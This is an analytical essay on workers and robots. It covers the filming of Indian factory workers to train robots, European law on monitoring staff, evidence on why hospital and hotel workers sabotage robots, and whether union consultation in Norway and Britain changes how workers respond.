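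The operator may have even less privacy. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes Chinese training centres that record human movement to train humanoids. One Shanghai company employs hundreds of young people who spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. They produce training data rather than operate a robot on a ward, but a remote operator would generate similar data about their own movements, which a supervisor could check.

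Robot makers could cheaply solve part of the problem by adding a light that comes on whenever a person is connected and a screen that shows that person's name. Coworkers would then know that someone was watching, but not whether that person's employer was keeping the video.

### Filming workers to train robots

Robots still have trouble with jobs such as sewing, and companies are trying to teach them with "egocentric data", which is video from cameras on workers' heads. According to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), thousands of Indian factory workers are wearing such cameras. Hadid and Khandekar's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) also describes factory workers whose employers have asked them to record themselves with GoPros.

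Two investigations cover trials in spring 2026 by Egolab.AI, a start-up that offered factory owners a free analysis of their workers' productivity in return for footage of them at work, which it wanted for robotics companies. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 workers at two unconnected garment manufacturers near Delhi, Pearl Apparel and Pearl Global. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* also draws on interviews with workers at Pearl Global.

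The workers heard several explanations for the cameras. At Pearl Apparel, personnel staff told some of them that customers would see the quality of the sewing and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. A personnel manager there, who had not been told the purpose either, said the footage would train future workers. At Pearl Global, the people handing out the cameras said they wanted to know what workers did during their shifts. One worker didn't believe this, since the factory already had cameras.

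A young tailor at Pearl Apparel and his friends prised open the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips showing their hands and their work, with everything they had said. Egolab claims it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. Both accounts could be true, because the workers saw the raw footage, but muting a conversation later doesn't help if someone at Egolab has already listened to it.

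Egolab's staff also recorded each camera's serial number next to the worker's factory ID, according to Scroll. A sample report from the productivity analysis named a "best worker" and a "worst worker", put a price on idle time, and noted that people had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. Anyone with the list of serial numbers could identify that person. The report was a sales document, and there is no evidence that Pearl Global's managers received one like it, but if they had, they would have needed very little else to identify individual workers.

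Workers changed their behaviour quickly. One worker couldn't talk to their spouse, wander about or use gutkha, a chewing tobacco, with the camera on, and sometimes switched it off. Others took theirs off to go to the toilet and didn't put it back on. A manager at Pearl Apparel told The India Forum that no worker wore the camera for all eight hours, although senior managers kept calling to ask why. Both factories dropped the trial after two weeks.

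The workers had reasons other than opposition to robots. The cameras grew hot and gave people headaches. Strikes over pay were spreading through the area at the same time, and workers at Pearl Global walked out twice. Some workers at Pearl Apparel had suspected that the footage was for AI, but most of those Scroll met at Pearl Global realized this after a video of them went viral and strangers commented on it. A tailor who learned the purpose from a reporter said he would have preferred not to wear the camera. Several workers doubted that a robot could do their job, and one asked whether it would ever stitch a coat properly.

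Pay was another grievance. Workers in these trials got a carton of mango drink. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that factories were paid to take part in such filming. An Indian woman who films herself slicing mangoes at home earns just over two dollars for an hour of video, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). In Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026), India's oldest trade union said that using workers to build automation tools adds to their exploitation.

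Egolab's documents describe its participants as volunteers, but the Pearl Global workers told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent. Egolab's head of business operations said the company had obtained it "in our own way" and did not elaborate. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the research firm Aapti Institute, thinks individual consent is the wrong safeguard and argues for collective rights over the data. Her reasoning is that a robot can learn to sew from a video without the worker being identified, and any harm would fall on tailors in general. This is persuasive for the robot training but less so for the productivity report, where it matters a great deal which worker is in the video.

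### What the law lets workers refuse

Indian workers had little law to rely on. Parliament passed a data protection act in 2023, but most of its privacy provisions, including those on consent, don't take effect until mid-2027. Employees in the European Union have more legal leverage, and German employees have the most direct way to use it.

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technical devices intended to monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "intended" to cover any device that can monitor people, whatever the employer's purpose. A delivery robot whose video could identify a porter would therefore probably need the council's agreement, even if the hospital bought it only to move linen, but a robot that keeps no data about individuals probably would not.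 If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, and the council can ask a court to stop the employer from going ahead in the meantime. The council can use this right to insist, for example, that the hospital delete video after a day and never use it in appraisals. The right applies only in workplaces with a works council, and it covers monitoring, not job losses.

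The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies whether or not a workplace has a works council, as long as the data relates to an identifiable person. An employer must have a lawful basis for collecting the data, tell people what it is for, and collect no more than that purpose requires. Regulators are sceptical of consent as a basis because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. The rule on purpose is especially useful to people who work around robots. A supermarket that films its floor to find spills can't simply start using the video to time a clerk's breaks. Workers can also ask for a copy of the data about them, which a tailor in Europe could have done instead of prising open the camera.

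The EU's AI Act adds a narrower ban. Since February 2025, employers have not been allowed to use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This could affect well-meant designs. Snackbot's participants all wanted the robot to detect when they were busy. A robot could still check whether someone was on the phone, but one that came back later because a nurse's voice sounded irritated might be illegal. The ban would not stop reports like Egolab's, which count idle minutes without inferring emotions.

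In August 2026 British ministers were consulting on workplace monitoring, and TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* reports that employers might have to consult staff before introducing surveillance tools. Such a duty would let workers ask where a robot's pictures go, but unlike a German works council, they couldn't delay the robot's introduction until they got an answer they could accept.

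## How and why do workers sabotage robots?

The garment workers near Delhi who switched off their head cameras were resisting a device that recorded them, but workers have also attacked and obstructed robots that only carried supplies. The best-known account is Matt Beane's *Robo-Sabotage Is Surprisingly Common* (MIT Technology Review, 2015). It describes what happened to semi-autonomous delivery robots that Beane observed at three hospitals in about 2013, when he was a doctoral student at MIT.

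### Bats, pens and the basement

Beane studied how robots changed the way people worked at three hospitals. Soon after the robots arrived, managers at all three noticed that some entry-level workers were sabotaging them. Workers kicked, punched and shoved the robots, hit them with a baseball bat and stabbed their "faces" with pens.

Much of the sabotage was quieter. Workers hid robots in the basement, moved them off their planned routes, covered their sensors or walked slowly in front of them. Most often, they used the robots as little as possible. Beane counts this as sabotage too, but it is closer to passive resistance, because a worker who carries the linen herself neither damages nor blocks the robot. Leaving minimal use out of the definition would remove the most common behaviour on Beane's list.

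The quiet methods require some knowledge of how the robot works. Anyone who knows that a delivery robot stops for people can delay it by dawdling in front of it. A robot that follows a set route may not be able to continue if somebody pushes it somewhere else. These acts are also easy to deny, because a porter who is walking slowly could just be tired and a robot found in the basement could have taken a wrong turn.

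The hospitals had stopped replacing departing staff who did similar delivery work. Most entry-level workers strongly disliked this, and both workers and managers attributed the sabotage to a long, frustrated argument about fair work for fair pay. Beane also found that the hospitals kept the robots partly to show that they were progressive, which probably displeased workers who were waiting for a new colleague.

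Yet workers at these hospitals also named the robots, dressed them and talked to them. Children on a cancer ward waited all day for a chance to walk with one, and an employee baked one a loaf of zucchini bread for Thanksgiving. Beane doesn't say whether anyone who was kind to the robots also sabotaged them. In their review of hospital robots, Rasmussen and colleagues found four publications in which morale and appreciation rose when staff brought a robot into their community in this way. But they also found nurses, doctors and cleaners who were uneasy about human-like robots or thought they had too much authority. Managers therefore can't assume that all staff like a robot because some of them have dressed it up.

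### Fear of losing a job

If workers sabotage robots because they fear for their jobs, those whose tasks the robot can do should be the most likely to sabotage it, and a credible promise of job security should reduce sabotage. Beane's entry-level workers fit the first prediction, but nobody seems to have tested the second.

There is better evidence that robots make people feel insecure about their jobs. In *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, Yam, Tang and colleagues ran two pilot studies and four main studies with quite different methods. In the pilots, people found robots more threatening to their jobs than algorithms or immigrants.

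| Design | Sample | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of areas, 2010–2015 | 185 US metropolitan areas | Google searches for job sites | Areas with more industrial robots per worker had more searches (β = 0.23) |
| Experiment with three articles, on robots in business, robots in general or work culture | 343 working parents of university students in Singapore | Self-reported job insecurity, and which of five online services people chose to discuss | Insecurity was higher after the article on robots in business (d = 0.37 and 0.35 against the other two), and more people chose the careers service (36 against 19 and 19) |
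| Three surveys a day for ten working days | 118 engineers at an Indian carmaker | Self-reported robot use, insecurity, burnout and rudeness to colleagues | Robot use predicted insecurity (0.22), which predicted burnout (0.18) and rudeness (0.20) |
| Experiment with an article and a writing exercise | 400 full-time employees recruited online | Self-reported job insecurity | Insecurity was higher after reading about robots (d = 0.50) |

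In the first row, β means that an area one standard deviation above average in robots was about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in searches. Robots and unemployment together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in searches. In the experiments, d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.35 means that roughly 64 per cent of the people who read about robots in business would feel less secure than the average person in the comparison group. The engineers' figures are in points on a seven-point scale. On days when they rated robot use one point higher, they rated their insecurity about a fifth of a point higher.

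The two experiments are the strongest evidence that robots cause insecurity, because they randomly assigned participants to read different articles. But reading about a cleaning robot that can sing is very different from seeing a robot replace a colleague. The searches and the choice of a careers service are the only measures that don't rely on self-reported feelings or behavior, and they could reflect ambition instead of insecurity.

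None of the studies measured damage to robots. The closest measure is rudeness among the engineers, who reported their own acts, such as putting a coworker down. The result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Robot use predicted slightly more rudeness through insecurity (0.04), but it was also directly linked to less rudeness (−0.11). Added together, these figures suggest that engineers were, if anything, a little more civil on days when they used robots more. Yam and colleagues suggest that the robots may also have helped people with their work, which seems likely because the engineers used them to run the production line.

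In the last experiment, some participants wrote a couple of sentences about why something they valued, such as their sense of humour or their friends, was important to them. Among people who had read about robots, this lowered average insecurity from 4.24 to 3.31. Yam and colleagues recommend such exercises to employers as a "costless" remedy. They didn't test whether the exercise reduced burnout or rudeness, and it would not fill a vacant post.

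In *Kicking the robots*, Shum, Min and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 frontline hotel employees in Nanjing about abusing robots. Of these employees, 80 per cent had worked directly with robots. They first rated how far they saw robots as a threat to human labour and how much they feared them. Two weeks later, they rated how much they abused robots. People who saw more of a threat were more afraid, and people who were more afraid reported more abuse. The link was weaker in teams that rated their leader as supportive and good at explaining change.

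This is the most direct support for the job-loss explanation, but it rests entirely on questionnaires, and something else, such as an unreliable robot, could have made people both frightened and aggressive. About 73 per cent of the variation in reported abuse lay between groups with different leaders, and only 27 per cent between people with the same leader. That points to another cause, because colleagues in the same team ought to differ more if private worries about the future were the main one. Fear also varied by department and was highest at the front desk and in the lobby bar. Teams may share habits or a robot that keeps getting in the way.

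Workers who fear robots can also quit. *Study*, from heise online, describes a Washington State University survey of 621 hospitality employees that linked fear of robots to resignations. At a hospital like those Beane visited, each resignation would have left another delivery job unfilled and given the remaining staff more reason to worry.

### Unfair treatment

Unfilled posts can make the remaining workers afraid of losing their own jobs, and also angry that management has kept the savings. If unfairness causes the sabotage, we would expect workers to sabotage robots even when their own jobs are safe, and to stop when pay or staffing improves. The workers and managers in Beane's study talked about fair pay, which favours this explanation, but the unfilled posts are consistent with both fear and anger. Evidence from a hospital that guaranteed everyone's job but still left posts unfilled would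 help to distinguish the two explanations.

Research on sabotage in general also points to unfairness. *Sabotage in the workplace*, by Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, found that injustice was the most common cause. People who felt personally mistreated tended to retaliate, while those who objected to how their employer distributed rewards tended to try to restore fairness. Saboteurs usually targeted whoever or whatever had caused the injustice. The study wasn't about robots, but its findings may apply to the hospital's delivery robot, which belonged to the employer and seemed to be doing the work of the missing colleagues.

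But unfairness doesn't always lead to sabotage. Nurses at Good Samaritan and care workers at Sakura also questioned what their robots cost, but mostly stopped using them. Perhaps they could stop because the robots hadn't taken over a colleague's job.

### Extra work

Robots that create work should annoy the people who load them, free them when they get stuck or walk around them, especially at busy times. The porters who interfered with the robots in the Danish basement fit this prediction, since the robots got in their way without helping them.

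For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent over 120 hours in two weeks following street delivery robots in Seoul and talking to the people around them, including owners and staff at 15 shops and restaurants. A motorcycle courier comes in to pick up the food, but a café owner had to take it outside and load the robot. Staff also had to watch a separate app and split large orders between several robots. If they were slow to open a robot's lid, the app kept beeping and then somebody phoned. One worker who was alone at the counter couldn't keep up.

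Shop owners responded by refusing robot orders when they were busy and accepting them again later, so they had no need to attack the robots. This was like the minimal use that Beane saw in hospitals, except that it was open and the system allowed it. The shops could refuse orders because they had joined the scheme voluntarily, mostly for the publicity, whereas a porter usually can't opt out of a robot that the hospital has bought.

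A robot that sounds helpful may not make up for such burdens. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward in which a delivery robot, combined with a communication app, had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. Nurses who made more trips felt more interrupted and more stressed, so a robot would have to reduce the number of trips to help much. A robot that has to be fetched or unloaded could easily add trips.

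### Losing control

A robot can also reduce workers' control over their pace and their space. If this loss of control leads to sabotage, we would expect workers to obstruct robots that they can't pause or refuse, and to stop once they have an acceptable way to refuse. Several of the quiet acts in the hospitals Beane studied look like attempts to regain control, especially walking slowly in front of the robot. But the same acts would also work as protests about pay, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

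Having to give way to a robot rarely seems to provoke sabotage on its own. The Seoul robots honked at pedestrians in their path or asked them to move, and the pedestrians usually stepped aside. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege". Workers such as porters may react differently, because they may have to give way all day rather than for a few seconds.

Experiments on people's sense of control have mostly looked at reactions other than sabotage. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which highly capable robots reduced people's sense of mastery, and people responded by preferring a clearer social hierarchy. A comparison of countries may be more informative. Researchers heard about workers obstructing robots in Britain but not in Norway, where employees tend to have more say, though the countries differ in other ways too.

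### Strangers attack robots as well

Some people hit or block robots for fun, or to see what will happen. This kind of play should occur among people with spare time, including those with no stake in the robot's work, and should fade as robots become familiar. Street delivery robots are a useful contrast to hospital robots, because most people who attack them neither work with them nor compete with them for jobs.

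In Seoul, people in the slower, more residential district sometimes playfully blocked the robots or touched their sensors, while office workers in the business district mostly hurried past. A motorcycle courier said everyone poked or tapped the robot at least once. Couriers had the most obvious reason to fear the robot, but they didn't see it as a competitor because they thought it was too slow, its wheels were too small and it couldn't work in the rain. This fits the job-loss explanation, since the robot can't yet do their job. The couriers' calm is weak evidence, though, because operators in ordinary clothes followed the robots, and some of the regulars had learned to spot them.

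Attacks elsewhere have been rougher. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports that people have kicked, beaten and defaced delivery robots in cities across the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) describes one that somebody toppled late at night. In 2015, somebody in the same city dismembered hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, and the attack prompted Beane's article. The psychologist Donald Hantula told Billy Penn, a local news site, that the robots were simply a new target for people who would otherwise have vandalised bus stops and street signs.

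Some strangers who stop robots are not playing. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor who regularly stood in front of delivery robots. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she intends to do it again. In Sheffield, people damaged delivery robots that Starship was testing. *«Убирайтесь с нашей улицы»* ("Get off our street"; Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Starship said it stopped the trial because it had reached its planned end. Starship would have a reason to prefer this explanation, but the damage may have made no difference.

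These incidents show that strangers kick robots without any dispute over pay, so a kick mark on a hospital robot doesn't prove that a worker had a grievance. The quieter acts are better evidence of one, because a passer-by can't decline to send linen by robot and wouldn't usually know which route the machine should be on. Hiding a robot once might be a prank, but someone who keeps doing it in the middle of a shift probably isn't doing it for fun.

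The evidence for unfairness and extra work is probably the strongest, because it comes from workplaces where people obstructed or avoided real robots. The studies of job insecurity are larger, but only the Nanjing survey covered what people did to the robot. The causes could also combine. For example, a porter who has to squeeze past a robot that seems to have replaced a colleague has at least three of these reasons to resent it.

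### Are they attacking the wrong machine?

Beane thought the hospital workers' resistance was misdirected. He argued that if technology destroys jobs and increases inequality, the main causes are networked computers and software, and robotics "isn't even a rounding error". People react to robots because robots seem to move with intention through the places where people live and work, whereas software is practically invisible.

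Yam and colleagues' studies partly fit this claim. Metropolitan areas with more robots per worker did not have higher unemployment in their comparison, and people in their pilots found robots more threatening than algorithms. However, the unemployment result covers only industrial robots between 2010 and 2015, and an area's overall rate can stay the same while particular workers lose their jobs. It also doesn't measure how many jobs software displaced. Beane's article has no figures for this either, and no study seems to have tested the claim directly since.

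Even if Beane was right about the economy, the workers were concerned about their own hospitals, which used robots for deliveries and had left delivery posts vacant. Office software might have eliminated far more jobs elsewhere, but a porter had good reason to connect the robot with the colleague who was no longer there. A better objection to blaming the robots is that managers decided to leave the posts empty.

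A worker could reply that the robot is the part of the change they can reach. A porter has no vote on the staffing budget and can't do much to a program on a distant server, but can leave a robot in the basement. That makes the delivery late, and someone in management has to find out why. Pen marks on a robot's face would also embarrass hospitals that kept robots partly for show.

Damaging a robot may not get workers what they want, even when they can reach it. Beane expected sabotage to change little and thought it might distract people from more important issues. It can also hurt people it wasn't aimed at, as the porters' interference hurt the kitchen staff in Denmark. If a hospital does withdraw its robots, it may hire more porters, or it may ask the ones it has to walk further.

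Software has advanced a great deal since 2015, which strengthens Beane's argument as it applies to office workers. If a language model is taking over a department's correspondence, a clerk who kicks the robot in the lobby is very likely attacking the wrong machine. Yam and colleagues' pilot studies also predate the wide use of chatbots, so people might now find algorithms more threatening. The argument has changed less for porters and cleaners, because a program can't carry linen without a body.

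The same advances in AI software can also make robots more capable. If a program eventually takes over a porter's job, it will probably do so through a robot, and the robot will still be the only part of the system in the corridor. But damaging it may achieve less than before. When a robot's skills are in software that its maker can copy to a replacement, the hospital loses some time and has to repair the machine, but the skills remain intact.

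### Why nobody knows how common sabotage is

No study gives a reliable rate of sabotage. Beane's article calls it "surprisingly common" and reports it at all three hospitals, but doesn't say how many workers took part or how often. Its evidence about the attacks appears to come largely from what managers noticed and what workers and managers said. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to count incidents and divide by a measure such as the hours the robots ran.

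Managers could easily overcount acts of sabotage. A dent may come from a badly steered trolley, and a robot may end up in the wrong place because it navigated badly. If a robot performs poorly, the manager who chose it may prefer to blame the staff. Memorable stories also spread, so three people who describe an attack with a baseball bat may all have heard about the same incident.

They could just as easily count too few. Walking slowly leaves no physical evidence, and colleagues may not report each other. A hospital that shows its robots to visitors has little reason to investigate who has been stabbing the robots with pens. Even the Danish kitchen staff, who depended on the robots, often couldn't tell interference from a breakdown, and a manager working elsewhere would know less.

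Surveys of workers may undercount sabotage. In Nanjing, the researchers handed out paper questionnaires before shifts with the support of the hotels' human resources managers, so some employees may not have wanted to admit to kicking the company's robot. Police records also miss some attacks on street robots. Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, told Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that the company pays to repair robots that people have kicked or ridden on, but doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous.

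A hospital could use its robots' logs to count knocks, covered sensors and unexplained detours per hour of use, which would at least let it compare one month with the next. Researchers couldn't tell malice from accidents using the logs alone, so they would also need to interview workers confidentially. Workers would need some assurance that managers wouldn't see the video, because otherwise they would have a new reason to cover the cameras.

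## Does a say in the decision change how workers respond?

If workers obstruct robots because they fear for their jobs or had no part in the plan, employers might prevent this by guaranteeing jobs and consulting staff early. Caroline Lloyd and Jonathan Payne, who study work and skills at Cardiff and De Montfort universities, have compared workplaces in Norway and the UK, where employers did these things to very different degrees. Norwegian unions are strong and have legal rights to take part in workplace decisions, while British unions can rarely bargain over new technology. Scotland's public hospitals are a partial exception, because unions there meet management in "partnership" forums backed by law and staff are guaranteed no compulsory redundancies.

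### Five hospitals in Norway and Scotland

In *Fewer jobs, better jobs?*, Lloyd and Payne (2021) studied three Norwegian and two Scottish hospitals. Each had more than 5,000 employees and between eight and 26 delivery robots, which moved carts of linen, food and waste. The hospitals had introduced the robots between 2006 and 2015. In 2018 and 2019 the researchers interviewed 34 people, including ten union representatives and six porters or service workers. The rest were managers, supervisors and technicians.

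Norwegian unions routinely joined the early planning, although one union leader said the hospital's director had already decided on the robots. In Scotland, managers discussed the robots with unions in the partnership forums. One regional union official went with managers to see the robots at a Norwegian hospital, and the visit helped to overcome initial scepticism. But another Scottish union officer said that managers "tend to do what they want". In both countries, unions concentrated on redeployment and fair treatment and left most of the robot planning to management.

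The robots did replace labour. Interviewees thought that one Scottish hospital would otherwise have needed 30 more workers, and that two of the Norwegian hospitals would have needed 15 to 20 more each. But none of the hospitals dismissed porters. Healthcare was expanding, so they could move people into similar jobs. Some older workers retired early or went to another hospital.

Before the robots came, some porters worried about losing their jobs or failing to cope with the technology. Once they knew their jobs were safe, most welcomed the robots, mainly because they no longer had to push heavy carts over long distances. Managers at one Norwegian hospital said absence among these porters had fallen from 19 to 8 per cent.

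The guarantees protected people's employment but not the content of their jobs. Norwegian hospitals created a better-paid post for the people who monitored the robots, whereas Scottish hospitals gave this work to supervisors and to porters on their existing grade. At one Norwegian hospital, some porters who used to do a mix of tasks now only moved patients. One union representative used to drive a truck, collect rubbish and deliver food, but now walked 25 kilometres a day. Unions tended to raise such problems only after they arose. These complaints were about the reorganisation, so a manager who asked staff only about the robots might never have heard them.

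### The story about British sabotage

Press accounts make the two countries look much less alike. DataIQ contrasts British workers who obstructed robots with Norwegians who gave them affectionate names. HCAMag's *Are employees sabotaging workplace bots?* cites The Telegraph as the source of Payne's remark about workers standing in robots' way. *UK workers are ‘sabotaging’ robots over fears they’ll lose their jobs* (2019) repeats the remark but adds that De Montfort University denies that Payne made these claims.

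Lloyd and Payne's 2021 hospital paper supports neither half of the contrast. It reports no deliberate obstruction in Scotland and doesn't mention staff naming robots in Norway. Norwegian staff did get in the robots' way by leaving boxes in corridors or carts in the wrong place. One manager there blamed people, mostly staff, for 85 per cent of the problems, but Lloyd and Payne don't suggest that anyone caused them deliberately. Affectionate names would be weak evidence of acceptance anyway, because workers also named the robots at the hospitals where Beane reported sabotage.

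The sabotage story does have a basis in *Robots, AI and work* (Lloyd and Payne, 2019), which describes an English hospital that does not appear in the later paper. Its managers did not guarantee redeployment, involve the unions or take the time to talk to staff about the robots. The unions opposed the robots and workers wouldn't cooperate. The researchers also heard reports that workers deliberately blocked the robots' paths or covered their sensors. Three years on, the hospital still used its robots far less than the other hospitals in the study did.

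Lloyd and Payne contrast this English hospital with a Scottish one. This is more useful than the newspapers' comparison with a Norwegian hospital, because workers in England and Scotland rely on the same unemployment benefits and have similarly weak protection outside the public sector. But the account of the English hospital is only a few sentences long, and its report of sabotage is second-hand. The hospital also made several mistakes at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

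### Food and drink factories

In *Food for thought*, Lloyd and Payne (2021) compared three unionised Norwegian plants with two non-union British ones and spoke to 36 people. The plants used industrial robots to pack boxes, stack pallets and pick up products. These robots don't move around among staff, so workers had less reason to complain about robots getting in their way.

One of the Norwegian drinks plants had cut its workforce from 3,500 in the 1980s to 800, mainly through automation. In 2011, a robotic picking system replaced 120 packers with 18 machine operators. The union still chose to bargain over the terms of the technology rather than fight it, because the company had closed a plant in another country after a strike over technology. A union representative said the workers there had "lost everything". Under the slogan "future technology with today's people", the union secured training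 for existing workers to run the robots, minimum staffing levels and a steady income for displaced workers while they looked for other jobs.

The union helped to bring the robots in, which is a form of acceptance, but that doesn't mean everybody liked them. If workers think resistance will close the plant, cooperation may be the least bad choice.

At the Norwegian confectionery plant, workers could influence the choice of machine. A project group with at least one operative, a safety representative, a manager, an engineer and a technician visited suppliers, compared quotations and discussed the layout. One operative said they could speak up if a machine wasn't right for them.

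At the British sandwich factory, managers announced the robots to an employee committee in slideshows. They promised to make nobody redundant, because the factory could hire fewer temporary workers instead. They wanted the committee's members to reassure colleagues rather than give an opinion. At the British drinks company, the employee forum dealt with matters such as an extra microwave in the canteen.

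Even so, Lloyd and Payne report no resistance to the robots at either British plant. Both plants had grown, and the robots took over some exhausting work. A supervisor at the drinks company remembered people stacking 50 tonnes a day by hand. The lack of resistance suggests that workers can accept robots without having any say in the decision. The researchers weren't measuring resistance, though, and unhappy workers may have left. The drinks company had relied on agency staff paid close to the minimum wage, and many of them didn't stay long.

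The researchers' later work covers digital technology in general, including tools for monitoring staff, so it is only indirect evidence about robots. De Montfort University's *Digital Technologies and Job Quality* (2023) summarises over 100 interviews with union officers and representatives in supermarkets, food and drink, banks and hospital administration. Norwegian unions generally had more influence than British ones, though they had more say in how employers introduced a technology than in which one they chose. In supermarkets, unions in both countries struggled to influence anything, partly because so many staff were part-time or soon left, which suggests that legal rights are of limited use where turnover is high. All the interviewees were trade unionists, so they may have overstated the difference unions make.

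### Consultation before and after the decision

For the Eurofound report *Human–robot interaction*, Riso and Adascalitei (2024) studied seven workplaces in five EU countries, including warehouses, hospitals and a restaurant, through interviews and focus groups with 61 people. Every workplace had some formal employee representation, but top management at all seven decided to introduce the robots and then informed employees and their representatives without actively consulting them. Eurofound's *AI and robotics in the EU* (2025) still lists "limited worker involvement" among the factors holding Europe back.

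Employee representatives put up little opposition at the seven workplaces. This is weak evidence that consultation is unnecessary, because the companies that took part were eager to share good experiences, and managers may have chosen which workers the researchers met. Such a sample can miss resistance. Cleaners at a Spanish hospital accepted cleaning robots largely because they trusted the human resources manager who explained them. When the same cleaning company tried to introduce the same technology at other sites, which Riso and Adascalitei did not study, workers resisted.

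"Consultation" can also mean different things depending on when it happens. Suppose a hospital plans to use robots to move linen. If managers ask the porters before the architects have drawn the corridors, the porters can ask for a separate lane. Once the lifts are in and the robots are on order, it is too late for that, but porters can still influence who gets retrained and who has to free a stuck robot. After the launch, they can report faults. Managers could call a meeting at any of these stages consultation, so asking what could still change at the time, and whether anything did, is more informative than asking whether workers were consulted.

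By that standard, a hospital laboratory in Sweden did more than the other workplaces in the Eurofound report. Its robot handles test tubes, and during the pilot the supplier worked on site and adapted it together with the analysts who would use it. Analysts could choose whether to use the robot, and new users had a mentor for six months. Staff welcomed this training as part of the job.

An Italian hospital did less to involve staff when it introduced a robotic system for preparing medicines. Pharmacy technicians had trouble reaching some parts they needed to restock, and nurses were reluctant to adopt the system at first. Staff told the researchers that the system would have worked better if someone had discussed certain features with them at the design stage. A good explanation afterwards might have reassured the nurses, but it would not have solved the technicians' problem.

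Asking workers for suggestions after the launch can give them a new worry. Workers at an Italian warehouse could use digital tools to suggest improvements to the robots. Riso and Adascalitei point out that the company could use this knowledge to automate more of the work, though they admit this is speculative. Workers who suspect this may withhold good ideas.

Consultation can still help workers when it comes late. The Scottish unions had little influence over the robots themselves, but the redeployment agreements mattered a great deal to porters. What unions can win at that stage depends largely on their rights. German works councils, for example, can withhold agreement to devices that monitor staff, whereas the committee at the sandwich factory could only listen.

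### Which part of having a say matters?

Having a say could change workers' responses in four ways. Early notice gives them time to ask questions and retrain. Influence over tasks lets them prevent problems, such as a robot that holds up the porters. Protection from dismissal means the robot can succeed without workers losing their jobs, and a share in the gains gives them a reason to want it to succeed. Workers got more of these in some cases than in others.

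| Workplace | Early notice | Influence over tasks | Protection from dismissal | Share in the gains | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian hospitals | Yes | Limited | Yes | Lighter work, better pay for some | Mostly positive |
| Scottish hospitals | Yes | Limited | Yes | Lighter work | Mostly positive after early fears |
| English hospital | Little engagement | None reported | No guarantee | Not reported | Non-cooperation, reports of sabotage |
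| Norwegian drinks plant with large job losses | Yes | Yes, through the union | Partial | High wages, income support after redundancy | Union support |
| British sandwich factory | After the decision | No | Promised, but not to temporary staff | None reported | No resistance reported |

Protection from dismissal probably does the most to prevent hostility. Workers at the sandwich factory had low pay and no influence, but they were promised that they would not be dismissed, and there was no open hostility. The Scottish hospitals also avoided open hostility, though they gave unions only limited influence over the robots. Early notice seems to help mainly when it comes with a promise of job protection, since otherwise it gives workers more time to worry or organise.

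The Norwegian drinks plant complicates this, because the union supported robots that eliminated hundreds of jobs. Its members had decent pay, a way to move into the new jobs and an income if they lost the old ones. Perhaps workers care less about keeping a particular job than about what happens to them if they lose it. That would explain why a redundancy package can partly substitute for a job guarantee.

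Influence over tasks seems to matter more for whether the robot is useful and whom it inconveniences. The porters in the Danish hospital basement interfered with robots that slowed them down. Clearing the hallway would have required asking the porters about the route, and a job guarantee would not have been enough. Denmark has a strong tradition of collective bargaining, so national institutions evidently don't prevent obstruction when a robot makes one group's work harder.

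A pay rise may not be necessary if the robot takes over a painful task. Scottish porters who helped to monitor the robots did not move to a higher grade, but they appreciated not having to push the carts. This ranking of the four steps is tentative because no study has given one group of workers a job guarantee and another a place on the planning committee and compared how they treated the robots.

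### Evidence from larger studies

Larger studies can test whether employee representation protects jobs, though they can't show whether workers help or obstruct robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants, some of which adopted robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker in a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker in a plant that had none. They then compared the difference between the two workers across plants with and without a works council.

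In plants with a works council, workers were about four percentage points more likely to stay with their employer if the plant had adopted robots. There was no such increase in plants without a council. About 12 per cent of all the workers had left after three years, so four points is a fair amount. Works councils also seemed to protect the wages of people in routine manual jobs, whose pay fell after robots arrived in plants without a council. The resulting difference in wages was about 3.5 per cent.

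Plants with works councils also trained a larger share of their workers. The gap was about five percentage points before plants adopted robots, rose to about 15 during adoption, and then shrank. This fits the Norwegian drinks union's policy of retraining existing staff. But the comparison is descriptive, and well-run plants might be more likely both to have works councils and to train more people.

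Among plants that had recently adopted robots, the share of robots kept behind fences was about 17 percentage points higher at those with works councils. Findeisen and colleagues treat fenced robots as a sign of quality, since they tend to be large and productive. But fences also separate robots from workers, so the results may be weak evidence of how staff would get on with a robot that shares their space.

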